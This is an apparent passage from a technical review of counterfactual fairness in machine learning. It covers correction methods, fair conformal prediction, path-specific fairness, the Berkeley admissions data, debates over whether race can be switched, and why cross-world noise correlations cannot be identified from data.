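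A further test used another method's latent variables and exact counterfactuals to measure how much each student's prediction changed with race. The average change was 0.148 after the correction and 0.136 before it. Those latent variables violated one of the correction's continuity assumptions, so the comparison is somewhat harsh. Still, the correction reduced unfairness under its own, weaker definition without reducing race's effect on individual predictions.

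The correction also depends on the quality of the ability estimate. In simulations, random errors in the estimate did little harm. When the estimate included part of a feature that A affects, unfairness at first rose in proportion to the amount included.

### Assuming that the record determines U

The other way to close the gap is to assume that, once A is known, each value of X corresponds to exactly one value of U. Abduction then leaves no uncertainty about U to average over. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* assumes this, and also that U and A are independent, to produce fair ranges of predictions instead of single numbers.

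Ordinary conformal prediction takes a finished predictor and measures its errors on a separate set of cases. For a target of 90 percent, it finds a threshold that is at least as large as about 90 percent of those errors, and gives each new person the range of labels within that distance of the prediction. These ranges contain the true label in at least 90 percent of cases overall, but they can change with A. Suppose a predictor expects a final mark of 65 for a student but would expect 75 if the student belonged to the other group. With a threshold of 10, the student's range is 55 to 75, but it would be 65 to 85 if the student belonged to the other group.

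The fair version measures a label's distance from the prediction under every value of A and averages the distances. If the two predictions are 65 and 75, a mark of 60 is 5 points from one and 15 from the other, so its average distance is 10. If the threshold is still 10, the range is 60 to 80 for both values of A. The method also averages the distances for the separate set of cases, so it keeps the 90 percent guarantee.

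On the law-school data, the new method reduced unfairness from 0.405 to 0, where unfairness is the share of the combined actual and counterfactual ranges that lies in only one of them. The average length of a range grew from 2.847 to 3.106. Merging the two ordinary ranges also gave 0, but with an average length of 3.570. Retraining the predictor to be fair first gave slightly shorter ranges, of about 2.96, so the new method's advantage is mainly that it does not change the predictor. The zeros depend on counterfactuals from a causal model fitted to the same data. Adding random noise to the exogenous variables raised unfairness only to 0.029, but this does not test the effect of errors in the model's equations.

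Repeated decisions make abduction harder, because A can affect a person's condition at each step and each condition affects the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a program for patients who take opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, software chooses between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counselor. The software learns its policy through reinforcement learning, which trains it to choose actions that maximize total reward over time. Here the reward is higher when a patient's self-reported risk of misusing the drugs is lower. If members of one ethnic group tend to report less pain than they feel, the software may learn to deny them calls from the counselor.

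Zhang and colleagues assume that each measured condition, and the reward, depends on a single noise variable and always rises with it. A person then keeps the same percentile in every counterfactual world. In the test-score model, our applicant is at the 84th percentile of group 1. The 84th percentile of group 0 is 75 points, so the counterfactual score is 75, as before. The assumption is weaker than assuming additive errors because it also allows groups to differ in spread. If group 0 had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the counterfactual score would be 80.

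The method rebuilds each patient's history one week at a time. It finds the percentile of this week's pain score among patients of the same group with the same previous condition and call. It then finds the pain score at that percentile in the other group, given the same call and the counterfactual condition it calculated for the week before. The policy receives one list of the patient's conditions under every value of A, and this list is the same whichever group the patient belongs to.

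In data on 207 patients, switching ethnicity changed 10 percent of the decisions under this policy, compared with 46 percent under a policy that used all the features and 17 percent under one that omitted ethnicity. For sex, the method did slightly worse than omitting the attribute, with 9 percent of decisions changing instead of 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, so that errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweighed the method's benefit. Average rewards were so similar across the policies, including a random one, that the data provide almost no evidence of how much fairness reduced rewards.

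The percentages for real patients rely on counterfactuals that the method itself estimated. Simulations with known counterfactuals give some independent support, because the method was fairer in them than every alternative except choosing at random. But the simulations used equations that satisfied the assumption about noise. Zhang and colleagues concede that this assumption is less plausible when the noise represents something that affects groups in opposite directions. If a circumstance raises reported pain in one group and lowers it in the other, a patient at the 90th percentile in one world could be at the 10th in the other, and matching percentiles would give the wrong history.

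## What it means to change a person's race or sex, and which effects count

All the methods above change a person's race or sex by setting A to another value and running the equations again. Someone has to decide what that change involves before the calculation can mean anything. Someone also has to decide which of its effects are objectionable, since a designer may want to remove some effects of sex on a prediction and keep others.

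*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) illustrates the first decision with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated as likely to reoffend. The rating draws on where he has lived and on his jobs, arrests, and convictions. In the counterfactual, Bob is White. That could mean that he was born to White parents, that his parents were also born to White parents, or that something changed further back. His schooling and family income might be the same or different. His White parents might have raised him in the majority-Black neighborhood where he actually grew up or in a majority-White one. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle these questions.

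Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair depends on what else changes when we change a person's race or sex. Suppose a risk tool uses Bob's neighborhood and schooling but not his race. If the counterfactual White Bob has the same neighborhood and schooling, the tool gives him the same rating and passes. If they change, his rating probably changes too, and the tool fails. In a causal model, neighborhood changes with race only if a path of arrows leads from race to neighborhood, so whoever draws the graph decides which White Bob is used in the comparison.

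### The objection that race cannot be switched on its own

Some critics think that no choice of arrows would help. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, attacks the idea that discrimination is the "treatment effect" of race, meaning the difference that switching race makes to an otherwise identical person. The argument has five steps:

1. A comparison isolates the effect of race only if switching race leaves the rest of the person unchanged.
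2. Race is a social category, not a biological trait. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created the American racial categories and turned skin color and other signs into markers of them.
3. These categories shape what a person's other characteristics mean to other people, so a person whose race changed would not be otherwise identical.
4. The only thing anyone can switch in isolation is therefore a sign of race, such as skin color or a name.
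5. Discrimination is wrong because of what the category means in a society, so the effect of a sign cannot by itself show that an act is discriminatory.

The last step treats discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act, as "chivalry" and "piety" do. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of an employer who dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason was her need for physical accommodations, not her pregnancy. To recognize this as pregnancy discrimination, we have to know what pregnancy involves and judge what is fair given those facts. A test that switched pregnancy but held the need for accommodations fixed would not detect the discrimination.

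Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the argument to criticize causal graphs. They reject modularity, the assumption that each cause-and-effect relation in a graph is a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. They imagine a graph with arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to Saturday services at a Jewish temple instead of Mass, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same and keep its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because Mass and the papacy are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call such relations constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, but one oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms make up a water molecule rather than existing first and then causing it.

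They say the same of sex. They think it is part of the social meaning of sex that more men than women apply to study mathematics. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of subject instead represents this difference as an effect of a bodily trait.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Race might be a biological trait, it might not exist at all, or it might be a social construction. If it does not exist, there is nothing to switch. If it is a social construction, they argue, we keep the concept to fight injustice and arguably cannot vary it apart from that purpose. That leaves biology, which they reject as scientifically outdated. The step about social construction is weak, because someone who thinks society assigns people to races can also think it might have assigned this person differently.

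Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as holding everything about a person fixed except race, but the definition holds only the exogenous variables U fixed. Test scores, schooling and neighborhood can change with race if they depend on race in the model. This weakens Kohler-Hausmann's argument too, at least against counterfactual fairness, because the two versions of a person need not be otherwise identical. But a critic can restate the objection as one about U. The insurer in the red-car example needs a measure of aggressive driving that would be the same if the driver belonged to another race. If racial categories influence what people count as aggression, there may be no such measure.

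### The replies

Kusner and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat setting A to another value as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They reject the assumption that a model with a variable for race must treat race as one separable trait. The reply is reasonable, but the modeler must then say which specific changes the shorthand covers, and this is unclear in Bob's case.

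Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, for the view that being unable to make a change is no reason to deny that it would have effects. This view rejects a premise of an older argument, which the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland summed up as "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann does not use that premise, and says explicitly that the trouble with switching race is theoretical, not practical. The reply therefore works against Holland's argument but does not affect the five steps above.

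Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie" and reconstructs it as the argument that, because race has many constitutive aspects and it is not self-evident that any single intervention could control them all, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. Silva is right to reject the inference, because a thing with many aspects can have effects through each of them. Silva then declines to argue further and quotes a jibe that many statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. Even if true, this does not answer the argument. The reconstruction also omits Kohler-Hausmann's third step, which is that if changing one aspect of race alters what the others mean, it is unclear what the separate effect of each aspect would be.

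Another reply starts from experiments that seem to switch race successfully. Researchers send employers matching job applications under names that suggest different races and compare the responses. Kusner and colleagues interpret these experiments as changing one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say this has become the predominant view in the causal inference literature. Those who hold it can accept that the experimenter switches only a sign of race and still hold that the effect of that sign amounts to discrimination.

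Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on a single perception of race, so we would first have to say what an employer perceives. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that these experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that the results persuade us because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their group. The two sides could therefore run the same experiment and draw the same conclusion from it for different reasons.

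Perceived race suits the study of how an employer or a language model responds to a name, but it makes counterfactual fairness a much weaker requirement. If we change only how the decision-maker perceives an applicant at the moment of decision, the applicant's test score stays the same. The university with the 70-point cutoff would then satisfy counterfactual fairness, even though our applicant would have scored ten points higher as a member of the other group. To include that difference, we have to change how teachers and others perceived the applicant over many years, and then we again have to ask what else in the applicant's life would have been different.

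Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that they can easily imagine a Catholic who never goes to Mass, because one person's habits do not change what Catholicism is. Their objection concerns the category. This concession helps the defenders, because counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant in a society whose categories stay as they are, so it does not require us to imagine sex or race without its social meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that individual cases interest us only for the general relations they reveal, and a modeler does fit the equations to a whole population. Still, the question about the applicant seems to me meaningful despite their objection, though it has several versions, and we cannot tell from a column labeled "race" which one a model answers.

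### Two routes to a rejection at Berkeley

Even people who agree on what changes can disagree about which consequences matter. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants. When Peter Bickel and colleagues examined each department separately in 1975, they found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination.

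Let A be sex, D the department and Y the decision. Sex can affect the decision along two paths, A → D → Y and A → Y. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form counts both. Suppose a woman applied to a competitive department but would have applied to one that accepts most people if she were a man. Her chances would have been better as a man, so the decisions violate the standard even if no committee considered an applicant's sex.

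In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues would accept an effect of sex on admission through the applicant's choice of department if that choice was under the applicant's control, whatever its cultural background. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this excuses the association of mathematics with men, which they see as the reason to care about sex discrimination in admissions at all. *Causal Fairness Analysis* takes a position in between, that society may be at fault for the incentives it creates but the university is not discriminating.

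Part of this disagreement is about who is being judged. An admissions committee in the history department cannot change who applies to it. A university that decides how many places each department offers bears more responsibility for the outcome, and a government that funds those places bears even more.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Path-specific fairness builds such judgments into the definition. The modeler marks some paths from A as unfair, and the comparison changes A along those paths only. In the version that Kusner and colleagues give, W stands for the inputs that lie on no unfair path, and w for this person's actual values of them. A predictor passes if, for every record and every prediction y,

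P(Ŷ(a, w) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, w) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the condition hold W at its actual value. If all paths from A are unfair, W contains nothing that A affects, and the condition is the same as the original. If the modeler permits the path through the department at Berkeley, the comparison holds the woman's department fixed and tests only whether the same application from a man would have had a different outcome.

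*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) develops this idea by restricting the average effect of A along the unfair paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) applies the requirement to individuals, defining a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the unfair paths alone.

The same predictor can be judged fair or unfair depending on which causal paths count. We can see this with the earlier applicant from group 1, who scored 65 points, by comparing a predictor that reports the raw score with the corrected predictor, (X − 70 + 10A)/5.

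| Predictor | Path through the score is unfair | Path through the score is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 65 becomes 75: fails | 65 stays 65: passes |
| Corrected score | 1 stays 1: passes | 1 becomes −1: fails |

The comparison changes both A and the score when the path is unfair, but only A when the path is permitted, so the score stays at 65. The corrected predictor fails in the second case because it gives members of group 1 a bonus for a gap the modeler has declared acceptable. Permitting a path can therefore rule out predictors that passed before, as well as allow ones that failed.

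Silva explains how to build a predictor when a variable lies on both kinds of path. Suppose sex affects an applicant's choice of subject, and both sex and subject affect an interview grade. The modeler permits the effect that runs through the subject but not the interviewers' direct response to sex. The predictor may use the subject as it is. It replaces the actual interview grade with the grades that this applicant would have received as a woman and as a man, with the subject unchanged. Silva warns that this is simple in concept but hard to carry out, because at least one of those grades is always unobserved.

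*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) marks variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the modeler accepts. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, a decision based only on department is acceptable. A proxy is a descendant of A that the modeler thinks should not influence the prediction, such as a name. A predictor avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy V to different values leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

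P(Ŷ | do(V = v)) = P(Ŷ | do(V = v′))

This last condition changes a name, not a race, so it avoids the dispute about what changing a race would mean. But like any interventional standard, it lets opposite effects on different people cancel out.

None of these definitions specifies which paths to permit. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World considered whether path-specific methods might meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, since they follow the effects of race through other parts of a person's life. But it noted that these methods still begin by changing race at the top of a graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, that separating the path through the department from the direct path relies on modularity. If the pattern of applications is part of what sex means, the two paths are not separate mechanisms.

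### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A court or regulator often starts from a gap between two groups and wants to know where it came from. Plecko and Bareinboim divide the gap into three parts. Write M for the mediators, the variables through which A affects Y, and Y(1, M(0)) for the outcome when A is 1 but the mediators have the values they would have had with A = 0. For a yes-or-no outcome:

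- The direct effect is P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1). Only the direct path changes.
- The indirect effect is P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1). Only the mediators change.
- The spurious effect is whatever remains of the gap P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0). It comes from variables associated with A that A does not affect.

With these signs the three parts add up to the gap. (Plecko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction and subtract it.)

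They use two invented universities to show why the division matters. At both, 50 percent of women and 70 percent of men apply to the less competitive of two departments. The first university admits 80 percent of applicants to that department and 10 percent of applicants to the other, regardless of sex. It therefore admits 45 percent of women and 59 percent of men overall. The second ignores departments and admits 10 percent of women and 24 percent of men. The gap is 14 percentage points at both universities, but it is entirely indirect at the first, where it comes from the choice of department, and entirely direct at the second.

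Neither university has a spurious effect, because nothing in the example influences both sex and admission. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, non-White defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. Part of that gap may be an indirect effect through prior offenses. Another part may be a spurious effect that arises because the groups differ in age, which race does not cause.

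Plecko and Bareinboim connect direct, indirect and spurious effects to American and European law. The doctrine of disparate treatment concerns direct effects, while disparate impact also covers indirect and spurious ones, except where an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity. Kohler-Hausmann rejects this way of distinguishing the doctrines because it assumes that race is separate from its social consequences.

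The direct effect can be zero even when some applicants were treated unfairly. Bhadane and colleagues point out that if one department favors men and another favors women, the two biases can cancel in the average.

### What the Berkeley records can show

Bhadane and colleagues used a public dataset covering Berkeley's six largest departments to examine what can be learned from the records about the direct path from sex to the decision. They first assumed that no hidden variable influences both the choice of department and the decision. Under this assumption, several definitions of fairness, including the path-specific one, lead to the same test of whether the decision is independent of sex within each department. A difference between the sexes would show unfairness, but decisions could still be unfair without one because effects on individuals can cancel, as they did when Y was Z XOR U.

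The assumption is doubtful. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original study because something like an applicant's state of residence might affect both department and decision. Technical skill could do the same. Department would then be a collider, affected by both sex and the hidden variable, so comparing men and women within a department would make the two correlate. Admission rates within a department could be equal despite discrimination, or unequal without it.

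Bhadane and colleagues therefore also used a test that allows for such hidden causes. If sex affects the decision only through the department, then for every department d and any two values a and a′ of A,

P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = a′) ≤ 1

This is because, without a direct effect, department d would either accept a given applicant or reject them, whatever their sex. The people it would accept if they applied as men and the people it would reject if they applied as women therefore have no members in common, so their shares of the population cannot add up to more than 1. The researchers drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and every one satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these records.

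That conclusion is correct, but it hardly depends on the committees' decisions. The inequality can fail only if the share of men who applied to a department and the share of women who applied to it add up to more than 100 percent. In the six-department data, the largest such sum is about 44 percent, so the inequalities would have held even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female ones. Explaining that pattern without a direct effect would require every applicant to be acceptable to the department they would have chosen as a man and unacceptable to the one they would have chosen as a woman. Nobody would believe this, but the test doesn't rule it out because it allows hidden causes of any strength. A more informative answer requires an assumption about how strong those causes could plausibly be.

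## Why the exogenous variables cannot be read off the data

The Berkeley records were inconclusive because hidden causes might link an applicant's department to the decision. The test-score model has no hidden common causes. But even if everyone agreed on its graph, A → X ← U, the applicant's counterfactual score would still be uncertain, because the records do not show how U enters the equation for X.

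In that model, scores follow X = 70 + 5U in group 0 and X = 60 + 5U in group 1. Keep the equation for group 0 and replace the one for group 1 with

X = 60 − 5U

U follows a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric around 0, so −U has the same distribution. Scores in group 1 still average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the records look exactly as before. An experiment that assigned people to groups at random would also give the same results under both models. But for the applicant from group 1 who scored 65, abduction now solves 65 = 60 − 5U, which gives U = −1 and X(0) = 70 − 5 = 65. The original equations gave X(0) = 75. With a cutoff of 70 points, the original model implies that the applicant would have been admitted as a member of group 0, while the new one implies that they would still have been rejected.

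The reversed equation describes an odd world, in which whatever raises a person's score in one group would lower it in the other. But less extreme models fit the records equally well. Give each person two noise terms, one for each group:

X(0) = 70 + 5U₀ and X(1) = 60 + 5U₁

Both terms are standard normal, jointly normal with correlation ρ, and independent of A. The applicant's record shows that U₁ = 1. Given this, U₀ has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so X(0) is normal with mean 70 + 5ρ and variance 25(1 − ρ²).

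| ρ | The applicant's score in group 0 | Chance of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 75 | 100% |
| 0.6 | mean 73, standard deviation 4 | 77% |
| 0 | mean 70, standard deviation 5 | 50% |
| −1 | exactly 65 | 0% |

Two of these answers appeared earlier as mistakes, but they were mistakes only because the original equation sets ρ to 1. Flipping A and leaving the score at 65 is correct if ρ = −1, and group 0's average of 70 is the best guess if ρ = 0.

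No experiment can reveal ρ, because each person has a score in only one group. Silva makes this argument for normal distributions in general, using a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person is above their group's average. In the test-score model, this is the corrected predictor from earlier, (X − 70 + 10A)/5. It gives the applicant 1, and would have given them U₀ in the other group. The two outputs are certain to be equal only if ρ = 1, so the predictor is counterfactually fair only for that value of ρ, even though the data are the same for every value.

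Changing the formula does not help. If ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, a person with any given score in group 0 could have had any score in group 1. A fair formula must then give every score in group 0 the same prediction as every score in group 1, so everyone gets the same prediction.

Silva notes that even experts can miss this assumption. An ordinary equation like X = A + ε sets ρ to 1, because it uses the same error term for every value of A. Kusner and colleagues warned in 2017 that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable.

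The same problem arises in medicine. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, proves that two populations can produce identical records but differ in what an untreated patient should have expected from treatment. Researchers often choose a value of ρ without mentioning it. They assume ρ = 0 if they predict the average outcome of similar treated patients, and ρ = 1 if they add the average effect of treatment to the patient's actual outcome.

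Extra measurements can narrow the range of possible values for ρ. Suppose that ability accounts for 16 of the 25 units of variance in test scores and has the same effect in both groups. If a survey measures ability, then ρ = 0.64 + 0.36r, where r is the cross-world correlation of the part of the score that ability does not explain. Since r is at least −1, ρ is at least 0.28. Bodik reports a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for a dataset on twins. Further measurements can shrink the unexplained part, but its cross-world correlation stays unknown.

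### Whether such assumptions are metaphysical

The statistician Philip Dawid attacked assumptions of this kind in 2000. Silva reports that Dawid called them metaphysical because no possible experiment could falsify some of their most general implications. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio distinguish predicting what a treatment will do, which does not require counterfactuals, from deciding whether a treatment caused something that has already happened, which requires them and has partly arbitrary answers. The rejected applicant's question is of the second kind. Dawid and Stephen Senn go further in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), arguing that treating both potential outcomes as real makes sense only if the universe is fully deterministic.

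Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for scientific predictions. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, and we can test the law by applying that current next. Pearl applies the same reasoning to whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have persisted without one. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and check whether those who had one good experience with aspirin benefit more than average later. This test assumes that people's characteristics stay the same over time.

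The aspirin test works because headaches recur and people can take a pill for one headache but not the next, but nobody can take one exam as a member of one racial group and the next as a member of another. Even if they could, U includes luck on the day, which can differ between the exams. The two exams would therefore show how scores on different days are related, whereas ρ concerns the same exam on the same day.

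Pearl also argued that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because a wrong assumption either has practical consequences, which let us detect it, or has none and is harmless. Counterfactual fairness is a counterexample. The value a university assumes for ρ can determine which predictor it considers fair, and so whom it admits. But the grades and careers it later observes would be the same whatever the true value of ρ, because they all come from the actual world.

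A later reply, *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), points out that data can identify every counterfactual in a linear model, so none is metaphysical if we can justify assuming linearity. That assumption would rule out the reversed equation, in which the effect of U changes sign with A. But both models fit the scores equally well, so the justification for linearity has to come from something other than the scores.

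*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise that depends on what U represents. When U stands for real things, such as revision and sleep, Beckers accepts Pearl's method. But sometimes U is only a device for turning a probability into an equation, and then a correlation between its values in different worlds describes nothing real. Beckers would put every real cause into the model and treat any remaining chance as independent across worlds, as Dawid had also suggested. If ability is the only real cause in the example above, then r = 0, ρ = 0.64, and the applicant's score in group 0 would have averaged 73.2.

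This gives a unique probability for each counterfactual without assuming determinism, but it requires a complete list of the causes of a test score. Beckers concedes that such lists may be very hard to find in practice. The clearest exceptions are systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Researchers usually get a unique answer by restricting the form of the equations. For example, the Level 3 law-school model assumes additive noise that is independent of A, so the group averages determine the effect of A. This assumption implies that scores have the same spread in both groups. Data can refute it by showing different spreads but cannot confirm it, because the reversed equation also produces equal spreads.

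The study of patients taking painkillers matched people by rank under a weaker assumption, that X depends on a single noise variable and always rises with it. A single noise variable excludes every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, and requiring X to rise with it in both groups excludes −1. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as strict monotonicity, meaning that X always rises or always falls with the noise. When A is categorical, the direction must also be the same in every category, because decreasing functions such as 60 − 5U are strictly monotone too.

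No set of continuous scores could contradict the weaker assumption, because we can always define U as a person's percentile within their own group, and X will then rise with U in both groups. Silva describes this construction and warns that the resulting U is mathematically arbitrary. Its existence is not evidence that it measures anything about the person. An applicant might reach the 84th percentile of group 1 through hard work, or through contacts who would not have helped a member of group 0, so calling the percentile "ability" is a causal claim that the scores alone cannot support.

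New measurements can sometimes expose a false claim about the exogenous variables. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating a counterfactual model as provisional and changing it if data on previously hidden variables contradict it. Suppose the university later records how many hours each person studied, and group membership does not affect those hours. If people at the 84th percentile of one group studied much more than people at the 84th percentile of the other, the percentile does not stand for the same thing in both groups.

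Rank matching also fails to give a single answer when X is discrete. Adapting an example from Beckers, suppose that a university accepts 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1, and that nothing influences both group membership and the decision. Two very different populations would produce these rates:

| Type of applicant | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in either group | 30% | 0% |
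| Accepted only in group 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Accepted only in group 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Rejected in either group | 50% | 20% |

Someone in group 1 whom the university accepted would certainly have been accepted as a member of group 0 in population 1, and certainly rejected in population 2. If there is a single noise variable, and raising it can only help an applicant in either group, then population 1 is the right one. Even then, the decision does not reveal U, because many values of U lead to the same decision. A rejected member of group 1 might have been accepted or rejected in group 0, and their chance of acceptance there is 20/70, or about 29 percent.

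### Images and other many-dimensional data

Ranks no longer work when X is several numbers. Suppose each person has a math score and a reading score, generated using two independent standard normal noise terms. If we treat the two terms as a point on a plane, rotating that point about the origin by any fixed angle leaves its distribution unchanged. The equations for group 0 could therefore use the original terms or the rotated ones without changing the distribution of the scores.

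Someone in group 1 might be one standard deviation above average in math and average in reading. Without rotation, the same would be true of them in group 0. With a quarter turn, they could instead be average in math and one standard deviation above average in reading. We can recover the noise exactly from the scores in both cases, so requiring the equations to be invertible rules out neither. An image has thousands of dimensions, so it allows far more rotations.

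*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) addresses this problem by requiring each equation to be an optimal transport map from U to X. When U and X are single numbers, this amounts to matching ranks, as before. When they have several components, it rules out the rotations, because they move points further than necessary.

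They prove that observational data then determine the counterfactual, assuming that U is independent of the observed causes of X and that the densities meet certain regularity conditions. They also fix the distribution of U in advance, because the choice can affect the counterfactuals. The strongest assumption is that the real mechanism moves points as little as possible. No observation can test this, and there is no general reason to expect it of faces or lungs.

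De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also claim that their counterfactuals preserve the order of individuals, which they consider important for fairness. This does not follow when there is more than one dimension. They compute a counterfactual outcome from an actual one by running one transport map backward and another forward. A step preserves order in their sense if the difference between two people before it and the difference after it never point in opposing directions. Even if each step does this, the combination may not.

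The method was tested on ellipses, for which the true counterfactuals are known. Each observation is a point on an ellipse. An angle gives the point's position, and U contains the two lengths that define the ellipse. Changing only the angle should trace out the same ellipse. The average error was 0.76 percent, compared with 607 percent for an earlier method. Without the transport requirement, the error was 2.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design.

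There are no true counterfactuals to compare with for chest X-rays, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues changed a patient's race, sex, age or disease in the model and checked whether classifiers recognized the requested attributes in the new image. The results improved greatly for race, but the researchers caution that such measures are not evidence of causal validity. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that if two methods both produce exactly the requested attributes, they score the same on every measure based on those attributes, however differently they change the rest of the image. A good score therefore does not show that the image still depicts the same patient.

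Many image methods run a generator backward to find an internal state that reproduces the original picture. Researchers often call this step abduction, but Vishnubhatla and colleagues call it inversion when the generator is not part of a fitted causal model. A brain scan depends on cortical folding, the depth of the slice and the scanner, and the internal state combines all of these in whatever way the generator encodes them. The conditions for identification have to be imposed during training and cannot be added afterward. The recovered state is therefore not a real cause of the scan, just as the percentile was not a real cause of the test score.

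### When U differs between the groups

All these methods also need U to be independent of A. Suppose group membership has no effect on scores, so that X = 70 + 5U for everyone, but U averages −2 in group 1 because its members tend to come from poorer families. Scores in group 1 again average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Our applicant now has U = −1 and would have scored 65 in group 0. Rank matching still gives 75, even though the noise is additive and X always rises with it, because the same rank no longer corresponds to the same U in both groups. Assigning group membership at random would expose this error, but nobody can do that with race or sex.

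U may be independent of A in the population but dependent on it in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues study this problem for models with independent noise in which nothing causes A or shares a cause with it. They treat sex at birth as nearly random in the general population and consider datasets that include only some people. A model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals only if changing sex would multiply everyone's chance of inclusion by the same factor. A census or a random sample meets this condition, but a dataset of law school applications probably does not, because the decision to apply depends on grades and test scores.

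The Adult dataset, a common test case in fairness research, visibly fails this condition. It comes from the 1994 US census database, and men are so overrepresented in it that changing a woman into a man would have to multiply her chance of inclusion by about 2.1. But the dataset includes everyone in the database who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so as a man she would have needed a chance of about 210 percent, which is impossible. No model of this class can therefore give the right counterfactuals for sex in this dataset, though meeting the condition would not have proved that one could.

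Fawkes and colleagues do not extend the analysis to race. A child's race is associated with the family's education, income and neighborhood from birth, so they consider independence implausible even before anyone selects a sample.

Selection also explains their example of the law school applicant whose disability limits study time, and whom a fitted model would treat as average. Let A = 1 mean having the disability, and use the original test-score model, in which the disability lowers anyone's score by ten points. Suppose that only people who score at least 70 apply. Applicants with the disability then average about 72 points, and those without it about 74. An analyst who has data only on applicants concludes that the disability lowers scores by two points. By this estimate, someone with the disability who scored 72 would have scored 74 without it, which is average for applicants without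 the disability. In fact, they would have scored 82, which is in the top 2 percent of that group.

Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important, but answers this example with the assumption, described earlier, that nobody would score lower without the disability. The analyst's faulty model already satisfies that assumption. If two applicants both scored 72 and only one has the disability, the model puts that applicant two points ahead, whether we compare the scores they would have with the disability (72 against 70) or without it (74 against 72). The correct difference is ten points. Silva's assumption gives the right direction for the correction but doesn't determine its size, which depends on people who never applied and are missing from the data.

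## Testing fairness with bounds, sensitivity analysis and uncertain graphs

An auditor who can't identify a counterfactual can often still put bounds on it. The university, for example, accepts 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1, and nothing influences both group membership and the decision. The gap in acceptance rates means that at least 20 percent of all applicants would be accepted only as members of group 0. At most 50 percent would be, since that is group 0's acceptance rate. The university rejects 70 percent of group 1, so between 20/70 and 50/70 of those rejected applicants, or 29 to 71 percent, would have been accepted in group 0, although the records don't show which ones.

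Statisticians call this approach partial identification. An interval is useful to an auditor if it rules out either fairness or serious unfairness, but many rule out neither.

### Bounds when the graph is known

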